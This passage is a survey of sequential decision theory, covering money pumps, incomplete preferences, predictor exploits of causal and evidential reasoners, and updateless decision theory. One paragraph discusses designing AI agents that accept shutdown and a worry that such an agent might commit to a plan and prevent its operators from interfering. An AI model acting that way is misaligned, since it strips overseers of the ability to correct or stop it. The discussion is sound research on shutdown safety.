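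Suppose Rhoda assigns a utility of 0 to winning nothing, 100 to $1 million and 200 to $5 million. She values L1, the sure million, at 100. L2 has a 99% chance of at least $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, so she values it at 0.99² × 100 + 0.10² × 100 = 99.01 and prefers L1. She values L3 at 0.11² × 100 = 1.21 and L4 at 0.10² × 200 = 2, so she prefers L4. She therefore has both of Allais's preferences.

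Suppose she now chooses between L1 and L2 in stages. Tickets 12–100 pay $1 million outright. If the draw produces ticket 11 or lower, the organiser will tell her so and let her choose between a sure million and a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million. Before the draw, she prefers planning to take the million, because that plan amounts to L1. But once she hears that the ticket is 11 or lower, she values the gamble at (10/11)² × 200 ≈ 165 and the million at 100. Suppose also that, before the draw, an insurer offers to cancel the later choice and guarantee her the million in exchange for $1.

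| Rhoda's way of choosing | Before the draw | If the ticket is 11 or lower | What she has overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Declines the insurance | Takes the gamble | L2 |
| Sophisticated | Pays $1 | Has no choice left | $1 million less $1 |
| Resolute | Declines the insurance | Takes the million | $1 million |

Naive Rhoda ends up with a lottery she ranked below L1 before the draw. She might still win $5 million, so her loss is certain only if she pays to exchange L2 for L1 beforehand and pays again to get the gamble back. Sophisticated Rhoda is certain to end up a dollar worse off than she would have been under another available plan. Resolute Rhoda pays nothing, but has to turn down a gamble she values 65 units more than the million she keeps.

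An agent with Allais's preferences can't avoid the problem by wanting the million at that point, because it would then want to abandon its best plan in the tree built from L3 and L4, which is to keep the gamble.

Buchak thinks both sophisticated and resolute choice show that such agents are rational over time. The philosopher Rachael Briggs disputes this for sophisticated choice. A defender of sophisticated Rhoda can say that the free million was never really available, because she would not have taken it when the time came. As in Newcomb's problem, the dispute is partly about what the agent could have had.

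Briggs also objects that parts of a prospect have no stable value for Rhoda. She prefers the gamble to the million when that is the whole choice, but prefers the million when tickets 12–100 pay a million too, so she cannot break a large decision into small ones and solve each separately. Buchak grants that her theory has drawbacks of this kind but maintains that Rhoda can simplify her decisions in other natural ways.

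Another philosopher, Richard Pettigrew, tries to include Rhoda's attitude to risk in her utilities, so that she would maximise expected utility. In his scheme, an outcome's utility depends on the gamble it belongs to. Buchak applies this scheme to a gamble whose four outcomes have utilities of 3, 5, 5 and 6, and gets 5.1, 5.5, 5.5 and 2.4, so the best outcome now has the lowest number. Subtracting 3 from all the original utilities should make no difference, since only the distances between them matter, but the scheme then gives 0, 2.2, 2.2 and 1.2, which ranks the outcomes differently. Buchak concludes that these numbers don't correspond to anything Rhoda prefers, and that her attitude to risk is separate from both her utilities and her probabilities. If so, making Rhoda maximise expected utility would take away something she cares about.

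Pettigrew has a further argument that does not involve a trader. He treats the value Rhoda gives to a bet as an estimate of what it will pay. For two 100-unit bets, one on heads and one on tails, she estimates 25 each. However the coin lands, one bet is worth 100 and the other nothing, so her squared errors add up to 6,250. Estimates of 50 each would have given 5,000. Buchak replies that this shows only that Rhoda's estimates are further from the truth, not that she will choose an act that is worse whatever happens.

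### Why the later self might cooperate

Jaffray (2013), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, quotes McClennen's description of resolute choice as "a cooperative arrangement between his present self and his relevant future selves". In Rhoda's case, both the earlier and later selves do better under the resolute plan than under the sophisticated one. Once the later Rhoda hears that the ticket is 11 or lower, she would most like to gamble. But if she were sure to gamble, the earlier Rhoda would have bought the insurance, and the later one would have $999,999.

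A critic will answer that Rhoda has already declined the insurance by the time she chooses between the gamble and the million, and she prefers the gamble. Gustafsson's separability implies that she should take it, while resolute choice requires her to keep an agreement from which she has nothing more to gain. She has not bound herself to that agreement, since she can still take the gamble.

Jaffray treats this as a problem of psychological feasibility. In game theory, players who can't cooperate should use sophisticated choice, and he asks why an agent's successive selves should do any better. He answers that they share many interests and can't hide their intentions from one another.

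### A rule for goods the agent cannot rank

The doctor needs less resolve than Rhoda. She prefers the village post with an extra $500 (A+) to the same post without it (A), and cannot rank either against the laboratory (B). In *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley proposes that such an agent follow a policy of never choosing an option worse than one it earlier turned down.

She holds A+, and the recruiter offers her B. She may accept, because she does not prefer A+ to B, but accepting means turning down A+. If he then offers her A for B, the policy forbids the trade, because she prefers A+ to A. She stays at the laboratory, and this goes against none of her preferences, because she never preferred A to B. Under the policy, she can end up with A+ or B, but not with A.

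The policy also stops the recruiter's longer scheme of four offers. If she has refused to pay $1 to keep the village post, the policy forbids her to pay $2. If she has refused a free move to the laboratory, it forbids her to pay for the same move. She can therefore safely refuse every offer, and has no reason to pay a dollar to guard against her own later choices.

Thornley proves that the policy never forces an agent to act against its preferences if those preferences are transitive and the agent foresees the offers. Suppose the agent has turned down X, and the policy now stops it from taking Y, which is worse than X, and forces it to take Z, which is worse than Y. By transitivity, Z is also worse than X, so everything the agent could still get is worse than X. But an agent that foresaw this would not have turned down X.

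If the policy works, it undermines Gustafsson's arguments for more than one axiom. His money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume complete preferences, as Thornley points out, so they do not apply to an agent that can safely keep its preferences incomplete.

However, the policy makes the doctor's choices depend on her past. A doctor who gave up A+ for the laboratory must refuse A, while a colleague who started at the laboratory may accept it. Huntley and Troffaes (2009), in *Characterizing Factuality in Normal Form Sequential Decision Making*, prove that some such dependence is unavoidable, because choices can be independent of the past only if they come from a complete ranking, with ties allowed.

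In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Sami Petersen (2023) develops a similar rule and proves more about it. At each point, the agent considers the plans its preferences permit and discards any that are worse than another permitted plan it could have followed earlier. The rule only settles choices that the agent's preferences leave open. Petersen shows that an agent using it never accepts a sure loss, even one that its preferences would permit. This holds for naive choosers as long as the chances of events don't depend on what they plan to do afterwards, and for sophisticated choosers without that condition. For resolute choosers, the result follows almost immediately, since they stick to a plan that was acceptable at the start.

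### Whether the gaps close over time

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, objected in an exchange with Petersen that such an agent's preferences become complete in practice. The agent picks a plan at the start and from then on behaves as if it had a complete ranking that favours that plan. Petersen calls this worry trammelling.

Petersen answers with the example of a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare hay with water, each five metres away in a different direction. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, anyone can predict that it will eat, but this doesn't show that it prefers hay, because it could just as well have set off towards the water. Similarly, a doctor who picks B from A, A+ and B today might pick A+ from the same three tomorrow, so her choice doesn't reveal a preference for B. She isn't indifferent between the two either, since adding or removing the $500 doesn't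 settle her choice. In *Pick the sugar*, the philosopher Seamus Bradley uses a puzzle about a diving holiday and a safari to argue that incomplete preferences can be rational over time. He thinks the link between what an agent prefers and what it may rationally choose is subtler than people usually assume.

Wentworth's objection is stronger when the offers come as a surprise. Suppose the doctor gives up A+ for the laboratory, expecting no further offers, and is then offered A. She has to refuse to avoid ending up with something worse than she gave up. She now acts as if she preferred B to A, although she still can't rank them.

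Petersen accepts that this can happen but proves a limit to it in cases without chance events. Suppose the options fall into classes, and the agent can compare options within a class but not across classes. However many surprises it meets, the agent can still choose freely among at least as many options as there are classes. For the doctor, these would be the best village post and the best laboratory post. If the surprises only rearrange the choices and bring no new options, she loses no freedom.

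An observer who follows one doctor through one career may still find a complete ranking that explains everything she did, but that ranking would be wrong about what she might have done if she had started differently. This may be enough for the doctor, who wanted to avoid declaring one kind of life better than the other and has not done so. Someone who designs a machine may care more about what the machine actually does.

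Thornley wants to use incomplete preferences to build AI agents that accept being shut down. Such an agent would have a preference between two courses of events only if shutdown came at the same time in both. Thornley hopes the agent would then have no reason to make shutdown more or less likely. Wentworth fears that it would settle at the outset on a plan in which somebody presses the shutdown button, or on one in which nobody does, and then prevent its operators from interfering. Petersen agrees that incomplete preferences alone do not rule this out, and relies on Thornley's further conditions on how the agent chooses under uncertainty.

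### Unknown odds and plans that don't survive the news

Ambiguity aversion is a dislike of unknown probabilities, as in Ellsberg's urn. Economists often model it by giving the agent a set of priors instead of one. The agent calculates an option's expected utility under each prior and judges the option by the lowest result. Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2020), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, compare the set to a board of experts with different opinions. The board adopts a policy if the experts agree that it is better, and otherwise chooses the policy whose most pessimistic assessment is highest. When news arrives, each expert revises their probabilities in the standard way.

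In an example from Jaffray, here with numbers filled in, news upsets a plan. A bettor faces Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow. She thinks that anywhere from 18 to 42 of the balls are black, and each dollar is worth one unit of utility to her. A host will toss a fair coin before drawing a ball. On heads, she can bet $100 on red, or bet $100 on black and receive an extra $2 whatever happens. On tails, she has the same choice with yellow in place of black.

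Before the toss, her best plan is to bet on black if the coin lands heads and on yellow if it lands tails. Her chance of winning is half the proportion of black balls plus half the proportion of yellow ones, which is exactly one third no matter how many balls are black. The plan is worth $33.33 + $2 = $35.33, while betting on red is worth $33.33.

Once the coin lands heads, the unknown proportions no longer cancel out. The most pessimistic expert thinks 18 of the 90 balls are black, so the bet on black is worth only $20 + $2 = $22, and she switches to red. If it lands tails, she also switches to red, but because of a different expert, who thinks 42 balls are black and only 18 are yellow. Both experts would have approved of the original plan.

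This makes the bettor exploitable. Suppose that before the toss, the host offers her a single bet that pays $100 for heads and black or for tails and yellow, plus $1 whatever happens. If she is sophisticated, she expects to end up betting on red if she waits, so she takes the host's bet, which is worth $34.33. Her original plan would have paid a dollar more in every case. In effect, she pays a dollar to avoid learning how the coin landed before she bets.

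One repair is to enlarge the set of priors until it is "rectangular". A rectangular set contains every prior that combines one expert's probabilities for the news with some expert's opinions after each possible piece of news, and those opinions can come from a different expert each time. In this example, the repair adds an expert who thinks there are 18 black balls if the coin lands heads and 42 if it lands tails. That expert gives the bettor's original plan only a 20% chance of winning. She now values the plan at $22 both before and after the toss, so she plans to bet on red and does so. Her choices after the toss depend only on what can still happen, and she doesn't need resolve to stick to her plan.

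Bastianello and colleagues derive the repair by requiring the enlarged board to keep all the old experts and to agree with the old board about how likely each piece of news is and how to judge policies once it arrives. But the new expert thinks the coin and the urn are linked, which none of the old experts thought. So the bettor has to treat a known one-in-three chance of winning as if it might be only one in five. To make her plans consistent, she has extended her dislike of unknown odds to known ones. She also needs to know in advance what kind of news to expect, because different news would require a different set of experts.

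The repair assumes that the agent revises each prior when it learns something. Organisations often draw a fresh range of possibilities around their latest estimate instead, as a retailer may do with new sales data. Yan (2026), in *The Price of Relearning*, shows that this can also break plans. Suppose an agent gives a hypothesis H a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, with 0.5 as its main estimate. It then sees a signal that has an 80% chance of appearing if H is true and a 20% chance if H is false. Revising every prior moves the main estimate to 0.8 and the range to about 0.63–0.90. An agent that draws a new range around 0.8 might instead use 0.7–0.9.

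The agent can take a safe payoff of 0.3 or a risky one that pays 1 if H is true and −1 if it is false. With the revised range, the risky option is worth about 0.26 in the worst case, so the agent planned to play safe. With the fresh range, it is worth 0.4, so the agent takes the risk. Judged by the revised range, the switch loses about 0.04. Yan calls the loss from rebuilding the range later the "Price of Relearning".

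The mismatch is easier to see in odds. The signal multiplies the odds under every prior by four, so the highest odds in the revised range are still about 5.4 times the lowest, while in the fresh range they are only about 3.9 times the lowest. Yan's theorem generalises this, assuming that evidence can be arbitrarily weak and that the ranges are closed, bounded and vary continuously with the estimate, all measured on a logarithmic scale of odds. Under these assumptions, a rule for drawing fresh ranges always matches the revised ones if and only if the range keeps the same shape around the estimate at every date. Two estimates can have ranges of different shapes only if no evidence could turn one into the other.

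The theorem has a corollary for evidence that can move the estimate in any direction. An agent with a real range of priors cannot have both fresh ranges that always match the revised ones and a range that shrinks to a single estimate while leaving every hypothesis possible. If it wants its uncertainty to shrink in this way, it must accept that its standard for judging plans will change. The theorem covers only exact matches, though, and a small mismatch may never alter a decision. Even with a perfect match, an agent may abandon its plan, as Jaffray's bettor can after revising every prior correctly.

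### How much the later self has to give up

Jaffray's remedy keeps the bettor's priors and makes her resolute to a degree that can vary. In the mildest version, each self promises only that every step she takes will belong to some undominated plan. A plan is dominated if another available plan does at least as well whatever happens and better in some case. The promise rules out the $1 bet, so the bettor waits for the coin and then bets on red. It protects her from money pumps and from paying to avoid information. But Jaffray also constructs a tree in which every step belongs to some undominated plan, yet the steps the agent takes together form a dominated plan.

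In a stronger version, the selves choose only among undominated whole plans. Jaffray finds candidates by maximising expected utility under many different probabilities, then works backwards through the tree, letting each self choose among them by the agent's real criterion. The agent therefore doesn't have to compare every possible plan. Jaffray thinks it unrealistic to expect later selves to accept every sacrifice, so he lets them reject plans that would lose them more than a set amount. Sticking to black after heads costs the bettor $33.33 − $22 = $11.33. If her later self will give up only $5, she has to settle for red. In other trees, there may be no undominated plan that every self accepts, and then cooperation fails.

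The doctor gives up nothing she prefers when she follows her policy, so keeping incomplete preferences is the easiest position to defend. The bettor and Rhoda must act against what they want at the time. If they refuse and rely on foresight alone, they will sometimes pay to avoid free information or to remove their own options. An expected-utility maximiser that revises its beliefs in the standard way has none of these problems.

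Resolute Rhoda still ranks outcomes as she did, and her original attitude to risk determines the plan she follows. If her values concern whole prospects, she has kept them. On that view, her sudden preference for the gamble reflects only part of the lottery, with tickets 12–100 left out. However, she still remembers those tickets when she hears the announcement, and she prefers the gamble by the same formula she used to make the plan. If what she wants at that moment is also one of her values, resolute choice has preserved her ranking of plans but stopped one of her values from guiding her. It is easier to accept that her values concern only whole prospects when minutes separate the plan from the act than when a woman of sixty has to carry out a plan she made at twenty.

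The answer also depends on how much of her life Rhoda plans at once. She values a single coin toss between 100 units and nothing at 25 units. If she plans two independent tosses together, and their utilities add, she values the pair at 0.75² × 100 + 0.25² × 100 = 62.5, or about 31 each. For a hundred tosses, she values each at about 47, close to the 50 that an expected-utility maximiser would give. If Rhoda makes one resolute plan for her whole life, she will therefore take many small gambles that she would refuse one at a time. Her caution will mostly affect the few large risks that the rest of her life can't average out.

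## How accurate predictors take money from causal and evidential reasoners

An agent can satisfy every axiom Gustafsson defends, keep the same preferences over time, and still lose money to someone who predicts its choices. Newcomb's problem doesn't quite prove this, because the two-boxer can deny that he could have had more than $1,000. A better test would be a case in which the agent loses money it could have kept by declining to take part.

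Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) describe such a case in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday she predicted his choice and put $3 in each box she thought he would not buy, so both contain $3 if she predicted he would buy neither. Buyer and seller both believe that her predictions are right 75% of the time. He values only money, each dollar is worth one unit of utility to him, and she can foresee the result of any randomizing device he has.

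Suppose the buyer follows causal decision theory (CDT). He cannot change yesterday's prediction, so his probability that a given box is full is the same whatever he does now. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be his probabilities that she predicted he would buy nothing, box 1 or box 2. Box 1 is full unless she predicted box 1, so its chance of being full is p₀ + p₂. Likewise, the chance for box 2 is p₀ + p₁. These chances add up to 1 + p₀, which is at least 1, so one of the boxes must be at least 50% likely to be full. Buying that box has an expected gain of at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so he buys.

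The seller expects the buyer to lose money. Whichever box he takes, there is a 75% chance that she predicted his choice and left that box empty. On average he gets 0.25 × $3 = $0.75 for his dollar, a loss of 25 cents. Once he has paid, he agrees with her, because he can then use his purchase as evidence about what is in the box. He could have foreseen this change of mind before paying. A buyer who follows evidential decision theory (EDT) considers that evidence before he pays, so he declines the offer.

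The seller could still profit if her predictions were much less accurate. Suppose she is right only 55% of the time, and puts $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. The CDT buyer thinks at least one box is worth $1.05 or more, so he pays $1 for it. The box he takes contains about 95 cents on average, so she makes about 5 cents a sale. This profit gives her a reason to look for buyers, whereas it is hard to see why anyone would act as Newcomb's predictor, who gives money away.

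### Paying to avoid one's own choice

An average loss may not trouble a defender of CDT, since the two sides disagree about which probabilities to use in the average. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore add a stage that makes the loss certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she tells the buyer that she will cancel the offer if he pays her 20 cents. She doesn't try to predict whether he will pay, and he cannot commit on Monday to a particular choice on Tuesday.

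On Monday the buyer knows he will buy a box if she offers him one. He concludes, as he would for any other buyer, that the box will probably be empty. He expects to lose 25 cents, so he pays 20 cents to prevent the purchase. He could have kept the 20 cents by refusing both offers.

Alex also paid to protect himself from his own later trades, but the buyer's preferences aren't circular and don't change over time. The buyer learns nothing relevant between Monday and Tuesday. He stops counting the purchase as evidence about the boxes on Tuesday only because it is now the act he is choosing.

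A CDT agent would pay to bind himself to one-boxing before Newcomb's predictor examines him, yet take both boxes afterwards. Oesterheld and Conitzer think he can justify this change of plan because he loses his influence over the opaque box in the meantime. They find no such event between Monday and Tuesday to justify the buyer's change of plan. They also point out that an EDT agent who expected to follow CDT on Tuesday would pay the 20 cents too, so the problem comes from the rule used on Tuesday. Resolute choice, which means sticking to an earlier plan, would not fully solve it. A resolute CDT buyer would save the 20 cents, but if he made his plan on Monday, he would plan to buy a box, because the seller has already filled the boxes by then.

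### Ahmed's insurance case

A related case is the philosopher Arif Ahmed's Newcomb Insurance. As Wolfgang Schwarz describes it in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* (2021), the transparent box is empty, and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor forecast one-boxing and nothing otherwise. The agent chooses one box or both. Before anyone opens the opaque box, he must also bet on whether the forecast was right. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. He is almost certain that the predictor foresaw his choice.

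| | Forecast one-boxing | Forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

By the time he bets, the agent has already chosen his boxes, and he trusts the predictor, so he bets that the forecast was right. A sophisticated CDT agent foresees this, so he takes one box if he thinks the predictor forecast one-boxing and both if he thinks it forecast two-boxing. Either way, a different combination of boxes and bet would have paid him $50 more, whatever the forecast was. If he takes both boxes, for example, he gets $25 when he could have had a guaranteed $75.

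An EDT agent does no better by this standard. He takes one box and bets "right", although taking both boxes and betting "wrong" would have paid $50 more. Ahmed wants to answer a familiar complaint against EDT, that a one-boxer knowingly takes less than he could have had. CDT's defenders can't easily make that complaint if CDT agents do the same over two choices. In *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective* (Ahmed 2018), he goes further and claims that some sequences of choices guarantee a CDT agent a loss. He blames the idea that agents considering their own acts cannot see, or may ignore, evidence that is plain to an onlooker.

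Schwarz defends the CDT agent by arguing that the agent controls only his present choice. When he picks his boxes, he cannot control his later bet, just as he cannot control the other player's move in a Prisoner's Dilemma. In Schwarz's preferred form of CDT, the agent takes one box, bets "right" and expects $125, although he knows that another sequence would pay more.

Hedden made the same comparison for money pumps, and Gustafsson's answer to him applies here because this agent, unlike the two players, wants the same thing at both stages. Schwarz admits that the result is puzzling, since nothing relevant seems to happen between the choice and the bet. His point about control explains why a CDT agent can't reach the better pair of choices, but not why an agent should want a rule that coordinates his own choices so badly. In *Escaping the Cycle*, Gallow presents a decision in which CDT seems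 to lead to exploitable behaviour and long-run poverty, but he thinks causal decision theorists can avoid this once they better understand when one decision counts as part of a larger one.

### Changing one's mind before choosing

Some defenders of CDT say that the buyer stopped thinking too soon. If he leans towards box 1, the seller has probably foreseen it and filled box 2, so he should take his own leaning into account. The philosopher James Joyce has developed this idea. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017), which rejects both CDT and EDT, shows how it works with an example. Death tells a man in Damascus that he will come for the man tomorrow. Death has already predicted where the man will be, and his predictions are never wrong. The man values his life at $1,000 and can either stay or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo.

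Suppose he begins 90% sure that he will stay. Death is then 90% likely to be in Damascus, so staying is worth $100 to him and fleeing is worth $899. This makes him more inclined to flee, but that makes Death more likely to be in Aleppo. He keeps revising until he thinks he is 50.05% likely to stay, when the two options are worth the same.

The buyer can deliberate in the same way until he leans equally towards each box and thinks each is 50% likely to be full. Each box then looks worth $1.50, so he still wants to buy one. Something has to determine which one he buys, and if the seller can predict the result, the buyer loses money as before.

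This is why defenders want to let the agent randomise. If the seller has filled one box and the buyer chooses by tossing a coin she cannot predict, he finds $3 half the time and gains 50 cents on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that CDT never gives him a positive reason to toss the coin. He will consider it only when the boxes look equally good, and he might instead settle ties by taking the left box. The seller could also watch him and empty both boxes if he takes out a coin. Tossing it would then cause his loss, so he would choose a box himself, and she would profit again. A computer program that always gives the same output for the same input cannot randomise, and a seller who knows its source code can predict it perfectly. People aren't very good at being random either. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly won 61% more rounds than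 it lost, over about 2.2 million rounds against human players.

In a case from Ahmed, Death is coming for the man as before, but fleeing is now free and a stranger offers him a truly random coin for $1. He will certainly die without the coin but has an even chance of living with it, because Death can foresee that he buys it but not how it lands. Whatever he believes about where Death is, CDT values at least one of staying and fleeing at $500 or more, and buying the coin at only $499. He therefore declines the coin and dies. In *On Dicing with Death*, Lu defends CDT by questioning two features of the story, Death's fantastic powers of prediction and the costly coin. The seller of boxes, however, can take money from a CDT agent without such powers.

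### Caution as a defence

Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, argues that in cases of this kind CDT favours the risky option only if the agent is neutral about risk. Caution could help an agent like Rhoda, who squares the chance of doing better than the worst outcome when she values a gamble. If she thinks each box is 50% likely to be full, she expects to either lose $1 or gain $2 by buying one, and she values that at −1 + 0.5² × 3 = −0.25, so she doesn't buy.

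Despite Rhoda's caution, a seller who is right 90% of the time could still take money from her by putting $5 in the boxes. She would value a purchase at −1 + 0.5² × 5 = 0.25 and buy, but the box she took would contain only 50 cents on average.

Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest a similar defence for a buyer who has several priors and judges each option by its lowest expected value under any of them. If one prior gives box 1 only a 25% chance of being full, and another gives box 2 the same chance, she values each purchase at −$0.25 and buys neither box. The same dislike of unknown odds cost the bettor at Ellsberg's urn a dollar, so an attitude that one exploiter can use against an agent may protect it from another.

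This buyer can still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, where two-boxing pays $1,000 more whatever the predictor forecast. Buying from the seller has no such advantage over walking away, since the chosen box may be empty. The seller's profits therefore count against a CDT agent who assigns each box a single probability of containing money and acts on the expected payoff, but they don't refute two-boxing. Spencer and Wells separate the two issues differently in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, rejecting the principle that an agent should always choose what does better in every state it cannot affect, but defending two-boxing on other grounds.

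### Whether losing to a predictor is irrational

Other defenders accept the losses. Schwarz gives the familiar reply that one-boxers are irrational even though they get rich. Oesterheld and Conitzer concede that any decision theory will do badly in a situation that rewards agents for following a different one. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, describes a case involving several choices where EDT agents predictably do worse than CDT agents, and says such cases exist for almost any pair of theories. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, also argues that getting rich in Newcomb's problem does not vindicate EDT, because its agents' success there does not generalise.

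These replies work well against an argument that only counts money. The seller's case is harder to dismiss because the buyer can decline and lose nothing. A CDT defender can say that declining is absurd too, because if the seller predicted it, both boxes are full and the buyer is passing up a $2 profit. No choice looks best to a CDT agent once he knows he will make it. But that doesn't help the buyer on Monday, when his own CDT calculation shows that Tuesday's purchase is a bad deal.

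The most recent defence of two-boxing, the statistician Radford Neal's *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (August 2026), focuses on how the predictor makes its predictions. Neal thinks philosophers have gone wrong by discussing Newcomb's problem in the abstract. EDT and CDT already disagree when the predictor is right slightly more than half the time, and someone could achieve that accuracy with ordinary statistics, by finding out how different types of people tend to choose.

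Suppose there are two types of people in equal numbers. Ninety per cent of the first type take only the opaque box, and ninety per cent of the second take both boxes. The predictor puts $1 million in the opaque box for everyone of the first type and leaves it empty for everyone of the second, so he is right 90% of the time. One-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers $101,000, because more of the one-boxers belong to the first type. But taking one box doesn't change a person's type. Within each type, everyone finds the same thing in the opaque box, and those who take both boxes leave with $1,000 more.

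Neal adds that EDT and CDT disagree only if the participant doesn't know how people of her type choose, so that her own choice gives her evidence about it. If a philosophy student knows that the predictor asked only what she studies, and that philosophy students nearly always take both boxes, she can infer that the opaque box is empty. She should then take both boxes under either theory.

Neal thinks an almost perfect predictor would have to simulate the participant's thoughts. If the right kind of processing is enough for consciousness, the simulation would be conscious and have the same experience as the real person, so the participant would not know which of the two she was. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to fill the opaque box, so Neal concludes that even CDT recommends one-boxing. This seems to work only if the simulated participant cares how much money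 the real one gets.

According to Neal, nobody could set up Ahmed's insurance case without fantastic technology. Simulating the agent's thoughts would make the case possible, and a CDT agent may then be unable to settle on a choice, but he argues that reasonable ways of resolving this indecision lead to a sensible decision.

Neal's view of predictors also makes the seller less alarming. If most people of the buyer's type choose the left-hand box, she can profit by filling the right-hand one, but only while the buyer doesn't know how she predicts. And if his deliberation ends in a kind of mental coin toss, as Neal thinks CDT reasoning sometimes must, knowing his type won't help her. So a person who reasons well may be fairly safe from her, though a program whose code she can read is not.

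### A letter about termites

EDT agents are safe from the seller, but a different predictor can exploit them. Soares and Levinstein describe a homeowner who has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A greedy but honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and forecasts whether she would pay if he wrote to demand $1,000. He sends the letter only if either there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she will not. He explains all this in the letter. The case is known as XOR blackmail, after the logical term for "one or the other but not both".

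When she receives the letter, if she follows EDT, she considers what she could infer about the house from each act. If she pays, she can be confident that there are no termites, and she loses only $1,000. If she refuses, she can be confident that there are termites, and she loses $1,000,000. She pays because paying is much better news.

The house either had termites or didn't before the blackmailer wrote. Unlike an ordinary blackmailer, who threatens to do harm himself, he has no power over the termites and doesn't claim any. The homeowner's disposition to pay affects only the circumstances in which he writes to her.

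| | Termites | No termites |
|---|---|---|
| She would pay | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 |
| She would refuse | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing |

Suppose 10,000 homeowners would pay and 10,000 would refuse, one house in a hundred has termites, and the predictor never errs. He writes to the 9,900 payers whose houses are sound, collecting $1,000 from each for a total of $9.9 million, and to the 100 refusers whose houses have termites, collecting nothing. Among recipients, every payer has a sound house and every refuser has lost $1 million. Across all homeowners, however, both groups have 100 infested houses, and the payers are $990 poorer on average. The comparison among recipients is misleading because the predictor chose them according to whether they had termites and whether they would pay.

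A CDT agent refuses, because paying costs $1,000 and changes nothing about the house. Defenders of EDT have a standard answer to some cases of misleading correlation. If a gene causes both cancer and an urge to smoke, a smoker already feels the urge, so she learns nothing more about the gene by giving in to it. Soares and Levinstein chose the termite letter partly because that answer fails here. However well the homeowner knows her own inclinations, what she can infer about the house from the letter still depends on whether she pays.

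EDT can also lead her to pay to avoid her own later choice. Before any letter arrives, she can work out that she will probably get one and pay, at an average cost of $990. If a neighbour offers to burn her post unread for $500, she accepts. Whether or not there are termites, she ends up $500 worse off than if she had kept her post and ignored the letter. She has a slightly better excuse than the buyer had on Monday, because the letter arrives between the two choices and gives her new evidence. But she knew in advance that this evidence would lead her to pay.

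Blackmailers this scrupulous are probably rare, but Neal also describes a more everyday case. A conscientious voter supports the liberal candidate, while most conscientious people support the conservative. She thinks that whether she votes is a sign of whether other conscientious people will. Under EDT, her voting would be evidence that her candidate will lose, so she should stay home to help her side, which Neal calls bizarre reasoning.

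### Rules and values

If the box buyer and the homeowner want only money and value every dollar equally, they rank all outcomes the same way and would accept the same bets on a coin or a roulette wheel. But the seller can still make money only from the box buyer, and the letter-writer only from the homeowner, because the two use different probabilities when an act is correlated with something it doesn't cause. Either could avoid the loss by reasoning differently, without changing any preference between outcomes. If Gustafsson is right, the doctor would have to change her preferences to avoid exploitation, by starting to rank her two careers.

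If the causal and evidential reasoners swapped rules, each would be open to the exploiter that took money from the other. An agent that follows functional decision theory, which Soares and Levinstein propose, refuses both the boxes and the letter because it considers what would happen if its decision procedure gave a different result.

A decision rule may be more than a tool for getting what one wants. The philosopher David Lewis dismissed EDT as "an irrational policy of managing the news", and many people share his feeling that an agent should try to make things better and not merely collect signs that they are good. If that feeling only reflects a view about how to get money, the buyer can drop it once he sees that it costs him 25 cents a box. But he may also care about what his own acts bring about, apart from what he ends up with. In that case, a rule that has him walk away from two boxes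 that are probably full would make him give up something he values besides money.

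## The case for choosing policies instead of single acts

The box buyer and the homeowner each lose money by making the choice that looks best at the time. Both would have chosen to refuse if they had decided before the seller filled her boxes or the blackmailer wrote. Under updateless decision theory (UDT), which the computer engineer Wei Dai first described in 2009, an agent always chooses as if it were deciding at that earlier point.

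The agent lists the policies open to it, works out the expected utility of each by its prior, and picks the best. Whatever it then observes, it does what that policy prescribes for that observation. The best policy is the π for which this sum is highest:

Σ P(o | π) × u(o)

The sum runs over all outcomes o, and P(o | π) is the prior probability of o if the agent follows π. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that under CDT and EDT, the agent instead looks for the best act, using the probabilities it holds after its observations.

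If one house in a hundred has termites, a policy of paying leaves the homeowner $990 poorer on average than a policy of refusing, so under UDT she refuses when the letter arrives. She can work this out after reading the letter, even if she had never thought about termites before, as long as she uses the probabilities she would have assigned before it arrived.

Choosing a policy in advance doesn't require ignoring later evidence, though it can sound that way. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill imagines a man whose prior is that he prefers avocado sandwiches to hummus, but who has since tasted both and prefers hummus. Choosing by the prior seems to imply that he should order avocado. Abram Demski, a researcher who defends UDT, replies that the man can choose the policy "order whichever I turn out to like", which is better than "always order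 avocado" even when judged by the prior. In most of life, the best policy is to do what an ordinary reasoner would do after learning the facts. The best policy differs from the ordinary reasoner's choice when what the agent would do in one case affects what happens to it in another, as when a predictor acts on its forecast of the agent's choices.

Wei Dai later found a flaw in his first version of UDT, which compared single acts using the prior. Suppose someone tosses a coin, shows the agent the result, and asks it to choose $10 or $20. They also simulate what the agent would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and pay nothing if the two answers differ. If the agent thinks there is an 80% chance it would have said "$10" in the other case, then saying "$10" is worth $8 and saying "$20" is worth $4. An agent that compares whole policies sees that saying "$20" either way is worth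 $20.

### Paying after the coin has landed

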